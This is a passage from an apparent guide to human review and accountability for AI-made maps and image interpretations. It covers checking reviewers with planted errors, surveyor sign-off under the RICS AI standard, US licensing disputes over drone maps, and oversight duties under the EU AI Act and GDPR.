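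Setter and colleagues recommend giving analysts valid reliability figures, but a single figure can mislead. Theirs was the share of boxes that were right, which does not measure how many targets the AI missed. In the flood example from the audit, 80% of the flagged buildings are damaged, but the AI misses about a quarter of all damaged buildings. The screen should show both figures, preferably for the region and type of building under review. If only a third of the flags are right, the radar results are a reason to test whether reviewers do better without the flags.

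### Limiting the workload

The experiments offer little guidance on how many cases a person can review well in an hour, because none of them varied the workload alone. Kahn and colleagues gave people less time in some rounds, but also hid parts of the aircraft.

AI assistance doesn't always save time. The chest radiologists took about 4% longer with the AI's probabilities. In Taib and colleagues' study, the median reading time rose from 25 seconds for a mammogram with no marks to 34 seconds for one with four or more, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. At those speeds, a person can read 144 unmarked mammograms an hour but only 106 heavily marked ones. A quota that counts scenes would put the most time pressure on reviewers of the worst-hit districts, where the AI makes the most marks.

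Careful methods also have to fit the time available. At 31 minutes per problem, an analyst using Lehner and colleagues' form could complete about 15 problems in an eight-hour day, compared with 25 without it. An office could keep the full form for decisions that are hard to undo, such as demolishing a house, and ask only "What else could explain this?" for the rest. Lehner and colleagues expected that a simpler version could work but did not test one.

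### Planting known errors

An office can test its own screen with planted errors, which should resemble real ones from the list of failures. For a GIS agent, the planted errors could include a buffer in feet, an outdated road layer and a missing district. For an image-interpretation model, they should include removed flags as well as false ones, because a test with only false flags would not show whether reviewers catch the kind of error that Taib and colleagues' readers missed.

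Planting errors can also train reviewers if the screen shows the right answer soon afterwards. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues' participants used even a weak AI well, probably in part because they got feedback after every image. Dratsch and colleagues' experiment suggests that a start without errors is risky, since their readers saw ten right suggestions in a row and then accepted many wrong ones. But no group saw an early error, so the experiment can't show how much the perfect start contributed.

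An office comparing two review screens needs about 80 planted errors on each to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in the catch rate from 60% to 80%. With ten on each, it could easily choose the worse screen by chance. It should also compare the screens separately for each kind of error.

Frequent planted errors may make reviewers more alert than usual, in which case the measured catch rate applies only while the planting continues. For example, if one real output in a thousand is wrong and the office adds 20 planted errors per thousand, reviewers will see errors 21 times as often. A planted error could also end up in a published map, so software should keep the correct version and restore it before release. Offices should run these tests on past disasters rather than insert errors into a live evacuation map.

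### Giving whole cases to one side

Agarwal and colleagues propose a more radical change than a better screen. They conclude that, because the radiologists combined the AI's answers with their own so poorly, most patients would be better off if either the AI decided alone or a radiologist decided without seeing its answer. In ordinary routing, by contrast, the expert usually sees the AI's label for each doubtful case.

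The calibrated model from the section on routing rated 10,000 buildings and was 99% confident about 6,000 of them and 90% confident about another 2,500. Suppose experts who work without its labels are right 90% of the time on every kind of building. If they judge only the 1,500 least certain buildings, they make 150 errors and the AI makes 310 on the rest, for a total of 460. If they also judge the 2,500 buildings with 90% confidence, the total is still 460, because they are no more accurate than the AI on those buildings. The extra work is worthwhile only if the experts have better information about them, such as photographs from the street.

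This division of cases depends on how people behave now. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that if radiologists learned to combine the AI's predictions with their own information correctly, many more cases should go to radiologists with AI assistance. A stronger AI than the one in this experiment, which came from a 2019 paper, would also change the division. The mapping office could measure expert accuracy on the same kinds of buildings with and without the AI's label, and revise the division whenever the model changes.

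Leaving cases to the AI alone also means that nobody catches the errors it makes with high confidence. That may be acceptable for a first estimate of regional damage. When someone has to inspect a building anyway, such as before a demolition, they should judge the damage before seeing the AI's label.

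## Naming the professional who answers for the result

Even a good review misses some errors, and someone then bears the loss. If an inaccurate site map leads a developer to pay too much for land, the developer will want to know who is responsible, whether they worked competently and whether they can cover the loss. A technical check doesn't establish any of this. In professional sign-off, a qualified person signs the result and accepts responsibility for it.

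### What a signature adds to a check

Suppose a developer is considering buying a site that stretches 200 m along a river and 100 m back from it. Nobody may build within 20 m of the bank, so 1.6 of the 2 hectares are usable. The developer hires a surveying firm, which has an image-interpretation model trace the bank on drone images and a GIS agent calculate the usable area. The agent draws the no-build strip 20 feet wide instead of 20 m, and the firm reports 1.88 hectares. At £1 million per usable hectare, the developer overpays by about £280,000.

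If the only safeguard was a quick look by an unnamed colleague, the developer may struggle to establish who was at fault. A signature identifies a person whose work a court can compare with the standard of care, which is roughly what a reasonably competent surveyor would have done. Professional indemnity insurance, which covers claims for losses caused by negligent work, may pay the developer. The surveyor's professional body can also impose penalties up to expulsion.

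A surveyor can meet the standard of care and still deliver an incorrect map. If part of the bank collapsed the day after the drone flight, the surveyor may owe nothing, but a strip in the wrong unit would be much harder to defend.

Sawhney, Storey and Bagust, who work for the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS), argue that an AI output becomes advice only when a professional interprets it and answers for it, because the system takes no responsibility. But a signature doesn't show how carefully the professional checked the output. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment did not become significantly more accurate when they could earn a bonus, so accountability may not make reviewers much better at finding errors either.

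### The RICS standard

RICS regulates surveyors who value, measure and manage land and buildings in many countries. *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (Pullinger and Rowlands, 2025) sets out RICS's rules on AI, which took effect on 9 March 2026. The rules bind RICS members and RICS-regulated firms worldwide, except where they conflict with local law.

Most of the rules apply only if an AI output has a "material impact" on the surveying service. A firm decides this by asking whether and how the output can influence the service. A summary of documents counts if a surveyor relies on it in a report, and so does a recommendation on which part of a building to inspect for a fault. A tool that only schedules the drone flight probably wouldn't count. The site map clearly counts, because the developer is paying for the area it shows. The firm must record its conclusion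 and reasons.

Before using the agent, the firm must also assess in writing whether AI is the most appropriate tool for the job. The alternative here might be to have an analyst draw the strip in ordinary GIS software. A policy that the firm reviews periodically can cover all jobs of the same kind. The firm then lists the agent in a register, with its purpose, date of first use and next review date.

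If another company supplies the agent, the firm must ask the supplier in writing about matters including gaps in the training data and the extent of the supplier's liability. If the supplier's contract limits its liability to £5,000, for example, the firm or its insurer would have to cover nearly all of the developer's £280,000 loss.

The firm also keeps a risk register, which must cover at least four general risks: bias, wrong outputs, limited information about the system and its training data, and what happens to the data the firm enters. For each risk, the firm records how likely and how serious it is, how the firm plans to manage it, how much risk it will accept, and a rating, such as red, amber or green. The staff who decide how the firm uses AI must update the register at least every quarter. The firm could use its list of failures to make the entries specific. For example, it could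 rate wrong units red and have software measure the width of every strip before release.

Before using AI, the firm must tell clients in writing when and why it will do so. The contract must state which parts of the work involve AI, how the client can object or seek redress, and whether the client can opt out. It must also state how far the firm's indemnity insurance covers the use of AI, "if available". A firm that doesn't know should ask its insurer before the first job. If the developer's plan to buy the site is confidential, the firm needs written consent from those affected before uploading the details to an AI system.

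### The written decision on the site map

The standard's main requirement is a written decision on whether the output is reliable enough for its purpose. A qualified, named surveyor who accepts responsibility for the use of the output must prepare the decision or supervise its preparation. After the firm has corrected the strip to 20 m, the decision on the site map might contain:

| Required content | Site map |
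|---|---|
| Assumptions | The water's edge in the drone images is the bank from which the law measures the strip |
| Concern about reliability | Trees hide 60 m of the bank |
| Reason for the concern | The model had to guess where the edge runs under the branches |
| What could lessen it | Someone could measure the hidden stretch on foot |
| Effect on reliability | An error of 3 m along the hidden stretch would change the usable area by 180 m², or about 1% |
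| Conclusion | Reliable enough to decide what to offer for the site, but not to place a building next to the strip |

If the surveyor had concluded that the map was not fit for its purpose, the firm would have to tell the client so in writing and give its reasons.

Writing down doubts may itself improve the review, as Lehner and colleagues' form did for image analysts. But the RICS list is more general and doesn't mention units or the CRS, so a surveyor could complete every row of the table and still miss a strip set in feet. The firm should add the main settings of the analysis to its own form.

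Different rules apply to large numbers of outputs. Suppose the firm also has a model measure 5,000 roofs for a housing association. Pullinger and Rowlands consider it generally unnecessary and disproportionate to examine and write a separate decision for each output. The firm must instead check random "dip samples" at regular intervals, and it remains accountable for every roof, including those nobody checked.

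The standard doesn't set a sample size or an acceptable error rate. A firm that checked 20 roofs might argue that it had complied, but even if it found no errors, the true error rate could be up to about 15%. A housing association that needs better evidence should put the sample size in the contract.

### What insurers' lawyers make of the standard

The law firm CMS published advice for insurers and their clients the day after the rules took effect. CMS's *RICS introduces mandatory AI standard for surveyors* (2026) predicts that the standard will inform the assessment of negligence claims and provide clear benchmarks for judging a surveyor's conduct. RICS will take the standard into account in disciplinary cases and expects courts to do the same. If a wrong map causes a loss and the firm has no reliability decision on file, the client's lawyers could use the missing record against the firm.

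The records could help either side. They are evidence of care if the surveyor noted the hidden stretch of bank and warned the developer, but evidence of a known problem if the surveyor noted it and did nothing. This may tempt surveyors to keep vague notes, which would be less useful for finding errors.

CMS advises insurers and brokers to consider how the standard affects their risk assessments, the cover they offer and their claims investigations. It also expects common practice to develop on dip samples and how to judge reliability decisions. Until then, competent firms may reasonably disagree about how much checking is enough.

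The standard has weaknesses. The firm decides whether an output has a material impact, and it must record that decision only when the answer is yes. A firm that wrongly answers no may therefore leave no record of the decision. The paperwork will also be a greater burden for a surveyor who works alone than for a large firm with a compliance department.

Sawhney and colleagues argue that breaking the rules will probably cost far more than following them, but they don't estimate either cost. As evidence, they cite a database of more than 1,300 cases in which people relied on false AI output, typically invented citations in court documents. These cases show that professionals sometimes fail to check AI text, but not how often surveyors miss errors in AI-made maps or whether the new records help.

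### Licensing and responsible charge in the United States

RICS can discipline only its own members and firms. But in the United States, state laws reserve surveying for licensed surveyors, so they also apply to a drone pilot who has never joined a professional body. *360 Virtual Drone Services LLC v. Andrew Ritter* (Wynn, 2024), a federal appeals court opinion, describes North Carolina's licensing requirements. Applicants need five character references, examples of their work, and a combination of education and experience. Someone with only a high school diploma must pass at least two exams and work under a licensed surveyor for nine years, or seven with an apprenticeship. Anyone who practises without a licence risks civil and criminal penalties.

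An unlicensed employee or assistant can do surveying work if a licensed surveyor has responsible charge, the legal duty to direct the work and answer for it. For example, an unlicensed analyst could run the GIS agent for a site map while the surveyor chooses the data and the CRS, approves the plan and examines the result. A surveyor who first sees the map when it is ready to sign has hardly directed the work, so responsible charge fits better with checkpoints throughout the analysis than with a single approval at the end.

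The law still covers work done with software. North Carolina's definition of surveying includes creating or modifying GIS data as part of a survey. But the exception for assistants was written for people, and it is less clear how one surveyor could direct an agent that produces hundreds of maps a day.

Chantell Cornett, who represents the public on Arizona's licensing board, discusses AI in NCEES's *Licensure Exchange* (2026). NCEES, the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying, brings together the state licensing boards. Cornett suggests that someone investigating a complaint should ask whether AI was the right tool, whether the surveyor or engineer used it properly and with appropriate oversight, and whether that person accepted full responsibility for the output, rather than simply whether they used AI.

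Cornett compares overseeing AI to supervising an intern and recommends starting with low-risk work, such as scheduling and summaries, before AI contributes to anything a professional signs and seals. This is a personal view, not a ruling by the Arizona board. Cornett also warns investigators to expect inconsistent guidance because states are passing different laws on AI.

### The drone maps of 360 Virtual Drone Services

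Cornett assumes that a licensed professional is involved. A dispute in North Carolina concerned whether someone without a licence may sell measurable maps. It involved drone images and mapping software rather than a GIS agent, but the state's definition of surveying covers both kinds of work.

Michael Jones, a former welder and IT worker from Goldsboro, taught himself photography and drone flying and founded 360 Virtual Drone Services in 2017. Besides filming weddings, he advertised orthomosaic maps, which software makes by combining many overlapping photographs taken from above. The software locates points that appear in several photographs, which corrects for lens distortion and lets the user measure distances and areas. Jones's website suggested that construction companies could use the maps to track changes in elevation or the volume of a gravel pile.

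It is unclear whether he ever sold one. In 2021 he testified that he had made between five and fifteen for paying customers, but in 2022 he testified that he had made none. He did sell aerial images with location data, and photographs on which he had drawn rough property lines.

In December 2018, the North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors told Jones it was investigating him for surveying without a licence. According to 360 Virtual Drone Services' *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2024), he replied that he had added a long disclaimer about his mapping services. He asked the board to suggest corrections and to tell him what he could lawfully do if his customers knew he was not a licensed surveyor.

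The board ordered Jones to stop in June 2019. Its list of unlawful activities included mapping, stating accuracy, providing location and dimension data, and producing orthomosaic maps. It rejected the disclaimer, saying the services "still fall within the practice of land surveying". If he did not comply, the board could seek a court order or a criminal prosecution. Jones stopped mapping but continued to sell ordinary photographs and videos.

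He sued the board in March 2021, arguing that maps are information and that the US Constitution's First Amendment protection of free speech gave him the right to sell them. During the case, the board said it would not act against a PDF map without measurable information, or against approximate property lines on a marketing photograph. But 360 Virtual Drone Services points out that adding a scale bar to the same image would make it an illegal survey.

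A district court ruled for the board in 2023. On 20 May 2024, three judges of the Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit, which covers North Carolina, unanimously agreed. They first had to decide whether the law regulated speech or professional conduct, because laws aimed at speech face a stricter test. Judge Wynn, who wrote the opinion, considered whether the maps had economic or legal consequences, whether the speech took place in a public space and whether the state was suppressing unpopular views. Customers would rely on the measurements, the sales were private and nobody objected to the maps' message. The court concluded that the law regulated conduct and affected speech only incidentally.

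The state then had to show only that it had a substantial interest and that the law reasonably fit that interest. It did not need specific evidence that unlicensed maps had caused harm. Jones's own expert had accepted that a faulty map could mislead a client about how much fencing to buy, or affect neighbours in a boundary dispute, and had agreed that without the law, the rule for clients would be "buyer beware". To show that small errors matter, Wynn cited a Massachusetts case in which a court ordered the removal of part of a condominium building that extended 13.2 inches onto neighbouring land.

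The court conceded that a disclaimer might have resolved the concerns about Jones's maps. But it decided that North Carolina may require a licence for such maps, because the state did not have to choose the least restrictive solution. The judges left it to the state to decide whether the requirement was wise.

In September 2024, Jones asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. The mapping company DroneDeploy and an association of drone operators supported him in the *Brief of DroneDeploy, Inc. and Drone Service Providers Alliance (DSPA)* (2025). The justices scheduled the case for seven private conferences and then, on 20 April 2026, refused without comment to hear it, according to Carolina Journal's *SCOTUS rejects NC drone company owner's licensing dispute*. The refusal left the Fourth Circuit's ruling in place but did not endorse its reasoning. 360 Virtual Drone Services' *Affidavit of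 Service* (2026) records that in May Jones's side served a petition for rehearing.

### The cases in Mississippi and California

Courts elsewhere have treated similar disputes differently. In Mississippi, the company Vizaline made aerial maps for banks and used a computer to add property boundaries. The state's surveying board sued to stop the business and take its profits. A district court dismissed the company's free-speech claim, but the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit revived it in 2020. It held that judges must apply the same test to licensing laws as to other laws when deciding whether they restrict speech. The appeals court sent the case back without deciding whether Vizaline should win.

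The two sides settled the case after Mississippi changed its law to exempt documents that carry a one-sentence disclaimer. A Mississippi company can therefore sell such maps if it adds the kind of warning that did not help Jones.

*Crownholm v. Moore* concerned a property-mapping company in California. In April 2024, the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit applied rational-basis review, the most lenient test, under which a law stands if the state could have had a legitimate reason for it. On the same day that it turned down Jones's case, the Supreme Court refused to hear this one.

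| Case | Maps in dispute | Appeals court's approach | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Vizaline*, Mississippi | Aerial maps with boundaries, for banks | The ordinary test for speech applies to licensing laws | Settlement after the state accepted a disclaimer |
| *360 Virtual Drone Services*, North Carolina | Drone maps and 3D models with measurable data | The law regulates conduct and needs only a reasonable fit | Board won |
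| *Crownholm*, California | Property maps | The law needs only a rational basis | State won |

The law may still change. Shortly before refusing both cases, the Supreme Court ruled 8 to 1 in *Chiles v. Salazar* that lower courts had not been strict enough in examining a restriction on occupational speech, in that case a counsellor's conversations with clients. Suderman (2026), writing for the Institute for Justice, the law firm that represents Jones and the California company, expects the ruling to strengthen later challenges. *North Carolina case on drone mapping license*, published by CLEAR, an association of regulators, notes that the wider question of licensing and speech remains open. A company that sells AI-made maps in several states therefore can't assume that one disclaimer will be enough in all of them.

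### Whether a measurable map should need a licence

Supporters of licensing argue that people rely on a map's measurements but usually can't check them. North Carolina's lawyers told the Supreme Court that the law protects consumers from people without the training to measure land accurately. A disclaimer can warn the customer, but it doesn't protect a neighbour who never sees it and later finds a wall on the wrong side of the boundary. The argument also applies to AI-made maps, because a map with the wrong projection can look as professional as a correct one.

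Opponents reply that many useful maps mark no legal boundary. 360 Virtual Drone Services gives the example of a farmer who wants to estimate how much of a crop a storm has destroyed. Anyone can already measure distances and areas on Google Earth, but its images may be older than the storm. Nine years of supervised surveying is a lot to require of someone who wants to sell a newer image with a scale bar.

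The law was also much narrower at first. North Carolina introduced a licence in 1921 but required it only for people who called themselves registered surveyors. The state made the licence compulsory for surveying work in 1959, when the law mainly concerned boundaries, and extended the definition of surveying to photogrammetry (measurement from photographs) in 1998.

The Institute for Justice reports that North Carolina's board has acted against at least six drone companies since 2018, and that Oregon's board has warned drone operators about calculating volumes and making 3D maps without a licence. These actions show that boards enforce the law, but they are not evidence that the unlicensed maps were inaccurate.

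The case for requiring a licence seems strong when a map will determine where someone builds or who owns a strip of land, because an error may harm people who never agreed to the risk. It is weaker for a map of a gravel pile, where the customer bears most of the loss and can accept a disclaimer. However, people can reuse a map for purposes it was not made for. The developer's site map was good enough for an offer, but a builder might later use the same file to place a wall. An office that sells such maps should print the permitted use and the responsible surveyor's name on the map itself, not only in a contract the builder may never see.

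Because the Fourth Circuit required no evidence of harm, its ruling doesn't show how much licensing protects people. Comparing disputes over maps in Mississippi and North Carolina since 2020 would be more informative.

### A proposed exam for geospatial work

A separate route to a licence could reduce the conflict by testing people on the work they do. NCEES president Elizabeth Beckett writes in the organisation's newsletter that new fields, such as detailed digital modelling of places, do not always fit existing licences and exams. Beckett would ask where the public is at risk and whether the current system deals with that risk, rather than license everything.

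NCEES's *Action Items and Conference Reports* (2026), prepared for its annual meeting in August, describes a proposal for a geospatial version of its professional surveying exam. The committee responsible for surveying exams found that the request met NCEES policy and voted to recommend that the board of directors develop the exam. The recommendation did not commit NCEES to offering it.

The committee seriously doubted that states would use the exam. It asked all the member boards, and 21 of the 25 jurisdictions that replied did not plan to use it for licensing. Because the committee expected so few candidates, it suggested offering the exam once a year instead of twice. People who passed might also be unable to work in states that did not recognize the exam.

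Another concern was that the public might be confused if geospatial experts who knew little about boundaries were licensed as professional surveyors. For example, a homeowner might hire one to settle a fence dispute. A separate title could prevent this, but the committee noted that many jurisdictions would find it hard to introduce a stand-alone licence.

The ordinary exam already includes some geospatial material. According to NCEES's *Principles and Practice of Surveying (PS) Examination Exam Specifications* (2026), 20 to 30 of the 100 questions in the version that starts in July 2027 cover professional practice, which includes researching deeds, official plans of land, GIS data and imagery.

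A new exam alone would not have given Jones a quick route to a licence, because North Carolina also requires years of supervised experience. A drone operator or GIS analyst who wants to sell measurable maps there will probably still need to work under a licensed surveyor, unless the state changes that requirement too.

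## Deciding what non-specialists may do with the result

Licensing limits who may sell a measurable map, but a GIS agent lets an office make its own. An officer with no spatial training can type a question and get a map within minutes, without a surveyor or analyst seeing it. The officer's freedom to act on that map should depend on whether such users notice wrong answers and who is harmed if they don't.

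### What studies of users found

*Towards a Barrier-free GeoQA Portal* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that answers questions about Munich, such as which buildings lie within 100 m of a park. The agent lists its steps and can show the intermediate results on a map. The researchers analysed questionnaires from 68 volunteers who had completed a tutorial and then explored the portal freely. The portal scored better than at least 75% of 452 benchmark products for attractiveness and efficiency, and better than at least half of them for clarity and dependability.

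These ratings are weak evidence of how people with no technical background would rate the portal, because the volunteers came from fields such as computer science, land surveying and cartography. Volunteers who knew less about GIS tended to find the portal less clear (a correlation of about 0.3). The analysis also left out 17 people who did not finish the tutorial, and they may have found the portal hardest to use.

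The study did not test whether users could notice a wrong answer. One volunteer commented that the portal had trouble finding cinemas, but other failures are much harder to see. In a separate accuracy test, the portal found only 78% of the matching places when a question used different words from the database, and a user looking at the map would have no sign that the rest were missing. The portal also searches a rectangle around a named district, so its results can include buildings in the district next door.

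*On the Use of LLMs for GIS-Based Spatial Analysis* (Pierdicca, Muralikrishna and colleagues, 2025) compared an agent with ten experienced analysts on six tasks in Pesaro, Italy. The analysts took 105 minutes by hand, and the agent took 27. All of the time saved came from repairing and merging data, which the agent did in 2 minutes instead of 90. The four mapping tasks took the analysts 15 minutes and the agent 25.

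The study's evidence about non-specialists is the opinion of the analysts, several of whom believed that less experienced colleagues could get meaningful results. The analysts trusted the output after reviewing it because it closely matched what they would have produced, but an untrained user can't make that comparison. In a separate test, the agent answered all ten simple questions correctly but only eight of ten complex ones. Pierdicca and colleagues accept that users still need a basic understanding of layers, attributes and coordinate systems.

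Both studies used models that are now old, but the newer ones that Pothuri and colleagues tested still made silent errors. Until someone tests whether lay users can spot wrong answers, an office should assume that they will notice a blank map but few other errors.

### One chain from question to letter

Suppose a council in an EU country has 20,000 homes in its area. An officer asks a GIS agent which ones are in the flood zone. The agent finds two editions of the flood map, picks the one from 2016 and overlays it on the addresses. It returns a list of 1,200 homes, and the officer sends each one a notice.

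The 2025 edition of the flood map adds 140 homes along a stream and removes 60 that a new embankment protects. If people keep using the earlier edition, owners of the 60 homes may lose a buyer or pay more for insurance, and the 140 households get no warning.

| | Could they have noticed? | Could they have stopped the notices? | What do they answer for? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the agent | Not in this run, but the agent could have reported that two editions existed | Only by building in a checkpoint beforehand | Defects in the agent, within the limits of the contract and the law |
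| Council | Yes, if its procedure had included a check of the flood layer | Yes, by requiring approval before anyone sends notices | The notices and the procedure behind them |
| Officer | Only if the screen showed the edition and the officer knew of a newer one | Yes, but nothing suggested a reason to | Following the procedure with reasonable care |
| Hydrologist, if consulted | Yes, if the officer showed them the map and its source | Only if the council had given them that authority | Their advice, based on what they saw |

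The officer, who had the power to stop the notices, lacked the hydrologist's knowledge, and the hydrologist had no power to stop them. A quick phone call might not have helped. If the officer had asked whether 1,200 homes sounded right, the hydrologist could reasonably have said yes, because the correct number was 1,280. The file would then have shown that an expert approved the map, even though the hydrologist had never seen it.

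Complaints would also mislead the council, because owners behind the embankment have a letter to object to, while the households along the stream received nothing. The council might conclude that its map was too cautious when its larger error was leaving homes out.

Who pays depends on national law, but residents will usually turn to the council first, because it sent the notices. New EU product liability rules, which cover software put on the market after 9 December 2026, let individuals claim from the maker of a defective product for injury or property damage, but not for a purely financial loss such as a lower house price. A developer could also argue that the agent worked properly and the council had left an outdated layer in its database.

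Li and Knoblauch (2026), in *Unbox Responsible GeoAI*, argue that those who govern such systems must define who has the authority to make decisions in a disaster, and how experts check a model that mistakes cloud shadows for floodwater. The council could do this on a single page that names who checks the flood layer, who approves the notices and who can halt them. The notices should also explain how to object. Jain (2026), in *The Critical Challenges of GeoAI*, warns that affected communities struggle to contest the output of opaque models. For example, an owner who can see the 2016 outline can at least reply that the embankment was built later.

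### Three groups of uses

An office can sort uses of a map by asking whether it can undo the resulting action, whether an error would harm people who never chose to rely on the map, and whether the action changes anyone's rights or duties.

| Use | Can the office undo it? | Could an error harm others? | Legal effect? | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating how many homes might flood, to plan a study | Nothing to undo | Not directly | No | Exploring |
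| Sending flood notices | Only partly | Yes | Depends on the notice | Acting after expert approval |
| Refusing a building permit | Usually, on appeal | Yes | Yes | Acting after expert approval |
| Ordering an evacuation | No | Yes | Often | Acting after expert approval |
| Choosing which drains to inspect first | Yes | Very little | No | Acting directly |

Anyone can explore, because a wrong answer does little harm while nobody acts on it. The main danger is a false all-clear. An officer who reads in the agent's answer that no homes are at risk may never ask a hydrologist, so exploration is better for raising questions than for settling them. Exploratory maps also often end up in presentations, where the audience may take them for finished work.

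If an action fails any of the three tests, an expert should approve the map first. For the flood notices, that expert is a hydrologist who sees the layers and has the authority to stop the mailing. The council can't fully undo the mailing once banks and insurers have seen the notices.

Acting directly on a map suits cases where people soon find out if it was wrong. For example, an inspector who finds that a drain marked as blocked is clear simply moves on to the next one.

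A small council may object that it has no hydrologist and that waiting for one also puts people at risk. It could share one with neighbouring councils, or have a hydrologist approve a standard method before the flood season. Without waiting for expert review, an officer could also publish a general reminder to check the official flood warnings, which would do little harm if the map that prompted it was wrong.

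### What must travel with the map

Maps reach people who know nothing about their origin, so four kinds of information should stay attached:

- **Date:** when the office ran the analysis and, more importantly, the date of each layer. A map that the agent made this morning can still show the flood zone of 2016.
- **Method:** which flood the zone represents, such as one with a 1% chance each year, and whether the agent tested the whole building or only its address point.
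- **Error estimate:** how many homes the map probably gets wrong, in each direction.
- **Unsuitable uses:** for example, setting insurance premiums, valuing a house or deciding where to build.

The error estimate is most useful as a number of homes. Suppose a hydrologist checks a random 400 of the 18,800 homes outside the mapped zone and finds three that belong inside. The estimate would then be about 140 missed homes, with a 95% range of roughly 30 to 410. Readers could overlook these homes if they saw only the overall accuracy, because the map labels 99% of the 20,000 homes correctly.

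The information should appear on the map image, because people share screenshots, and in the data file, because someone may load the list of homes into another system without opening the map.

A disclaimer can warn readers against unsuitable uses and sometimes limit what a customer can claim under a contract. It works best when it states something specific that readers can check, such as "This map uses the 2016 flood outline", rather than "this map may contain errors", which is true of every map. But no disclaimer corrects the map or reaches the 140 households that received no letter. A council would also struggle to justify refusing a permit based on a map it tells people not to rely on.

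### What the EU AI Act requires

Most duties in the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, apply only to "high-risk" systems. Article 14 covers system design, which is the responsibility of the provider, usually the developer. Article 26 sets duties for the deployer, which here would be the council.

Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, people must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the design must enable them to:

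- understand its abilities and limits, and detect malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely

Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, a GIS agent would probably have to show at least which layers it used. The article's duty to make reviewers aware of automation bias is weak, because a reviewer can know about the bias and still accept a wrong map. The article requires two people to confirm a result separately only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd, and it allows exceptions even there.

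The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and to give them support. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, keep the system's logs for at least six months, and suspend use if they have reason to think the system presents a risk. Any input data they control must be relevant and sufficiently representative. A council would struggle to defend the 2016 flood map under that rule. Article 26 doesn't define competence, so it is unclear whether the overseer of a flood map must be a hydrologist or could be an officer who has taken a short course.

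### Which spatial uses are high-risk

The Act lists high-risk uses in Annex III, and some of them are spatial. The European Commission's *Essential Services* and the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* give draft examples:

| Use | Draft classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting a wildfire's path and recommending where to send crews | High-risk | It directs emergency services |
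| Ranking applicants for social housing by factors that include location | High-risk | It affects access to an essential benefit |
| Linking live water levels to lock management to protect road traffic | High-risk | It directly protects people and property |
| Interpreting flood data to help place crews in advance, if analysts and the commander confirm the assessment | Exempt | It only prepares a human assessment |
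| Showing a commander where casualties are | Exempt | It organizes facts without ranking people |
| Identifying flood-prone regions | Not high-risk | It is general forecasting, with no link to dispatch |
| Analysing traffic flow without changing any signals | Not high-risk | It has no direct safety function |

These classifications may change. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) went out for comment in May. The compliance company Secure Privacy reports that the Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of 2026. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the guidelines are not binding, but national authorities are expected to follow the Commission's approach.

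On these examples, the council's flood notices are probably not high-risk, because the council doesn't use them to dispatch responders or decide on benefits. The same list could become high-risk if the council used it to decide which streets rescue boats visit first or who qualifies for essential relief payments. Permit decisions also appear to fall outside Annex III, even though an owner can lose the right to build because of a wrong buffer. An office therefore can't use the legal category as its only measure of harm.

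Legal responsibility depends more on the intended purpose than on the software. Under Article 25, a council that gives a general-purpose agent a high-risk purpose can legally become its provider and take on the provider's duties. Dividing the work among several agents may not avoid this, since the law firm Arthur Cox says the draft guidelines also cover agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose.

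### When the duties apply

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The final amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union, took effect in July and set new dates:

| Date | Systems |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk uses in Annex III, such as emergency dispatch, public benefits and critical infrastructure |
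| 2 August 2028 | High-risk AI in products under the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as lifts |
| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

A system already on the market when its compliance date arrives is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. For public authorities, the exemption ends in 2030. A council that installs a dispatch system in 2027 might therefore use it for about three years before Articles 14 and 26 apply.

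Whatever the risk category of the council's agent, its deployer must already take measures to support AI literacy among staff. The amendment specifies that deployers need not guarantee any particular level of literacy. A short exercise with an outdated flood layer would be more useful than a general talk about AI.

### Decisions without a person

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018, and the amendment to the AI Act leaves it in place. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. This right does not apply if a contract requires the decision, the law authorizes it with safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented to it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention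 and contest the decision.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on people. A flood notice that only advises residents to check their insurance probably has no such effect, but an automatic refusal of a permit or a relief payment does. The restriction would still apply if an officer clicked "send all" to issue the refusals, because guidelines from EU data protection authorities require meaningful involvement by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

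The rule can also apply to the analysis itself. In a 2023 case about credit scores from the German company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score is already an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it to grant or refuse credit. By analogy, an agent's label of "inside the flood zone" might count as an automated decision if officers almost always refuse permits because of it.

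### Whether oversight rules protect people or systems

All these rules assume that a human overseer makes the system safer. Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and argued that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require. In Green's view, the policies also legitimize flawed systems by giving a false sense of security, and they let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility. Green would instead require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, and to present evidence that people can oversee it, before the public reviews and approves the plan. Under this proposal, the council would have to show in a trial that its officers notice outdated layers.

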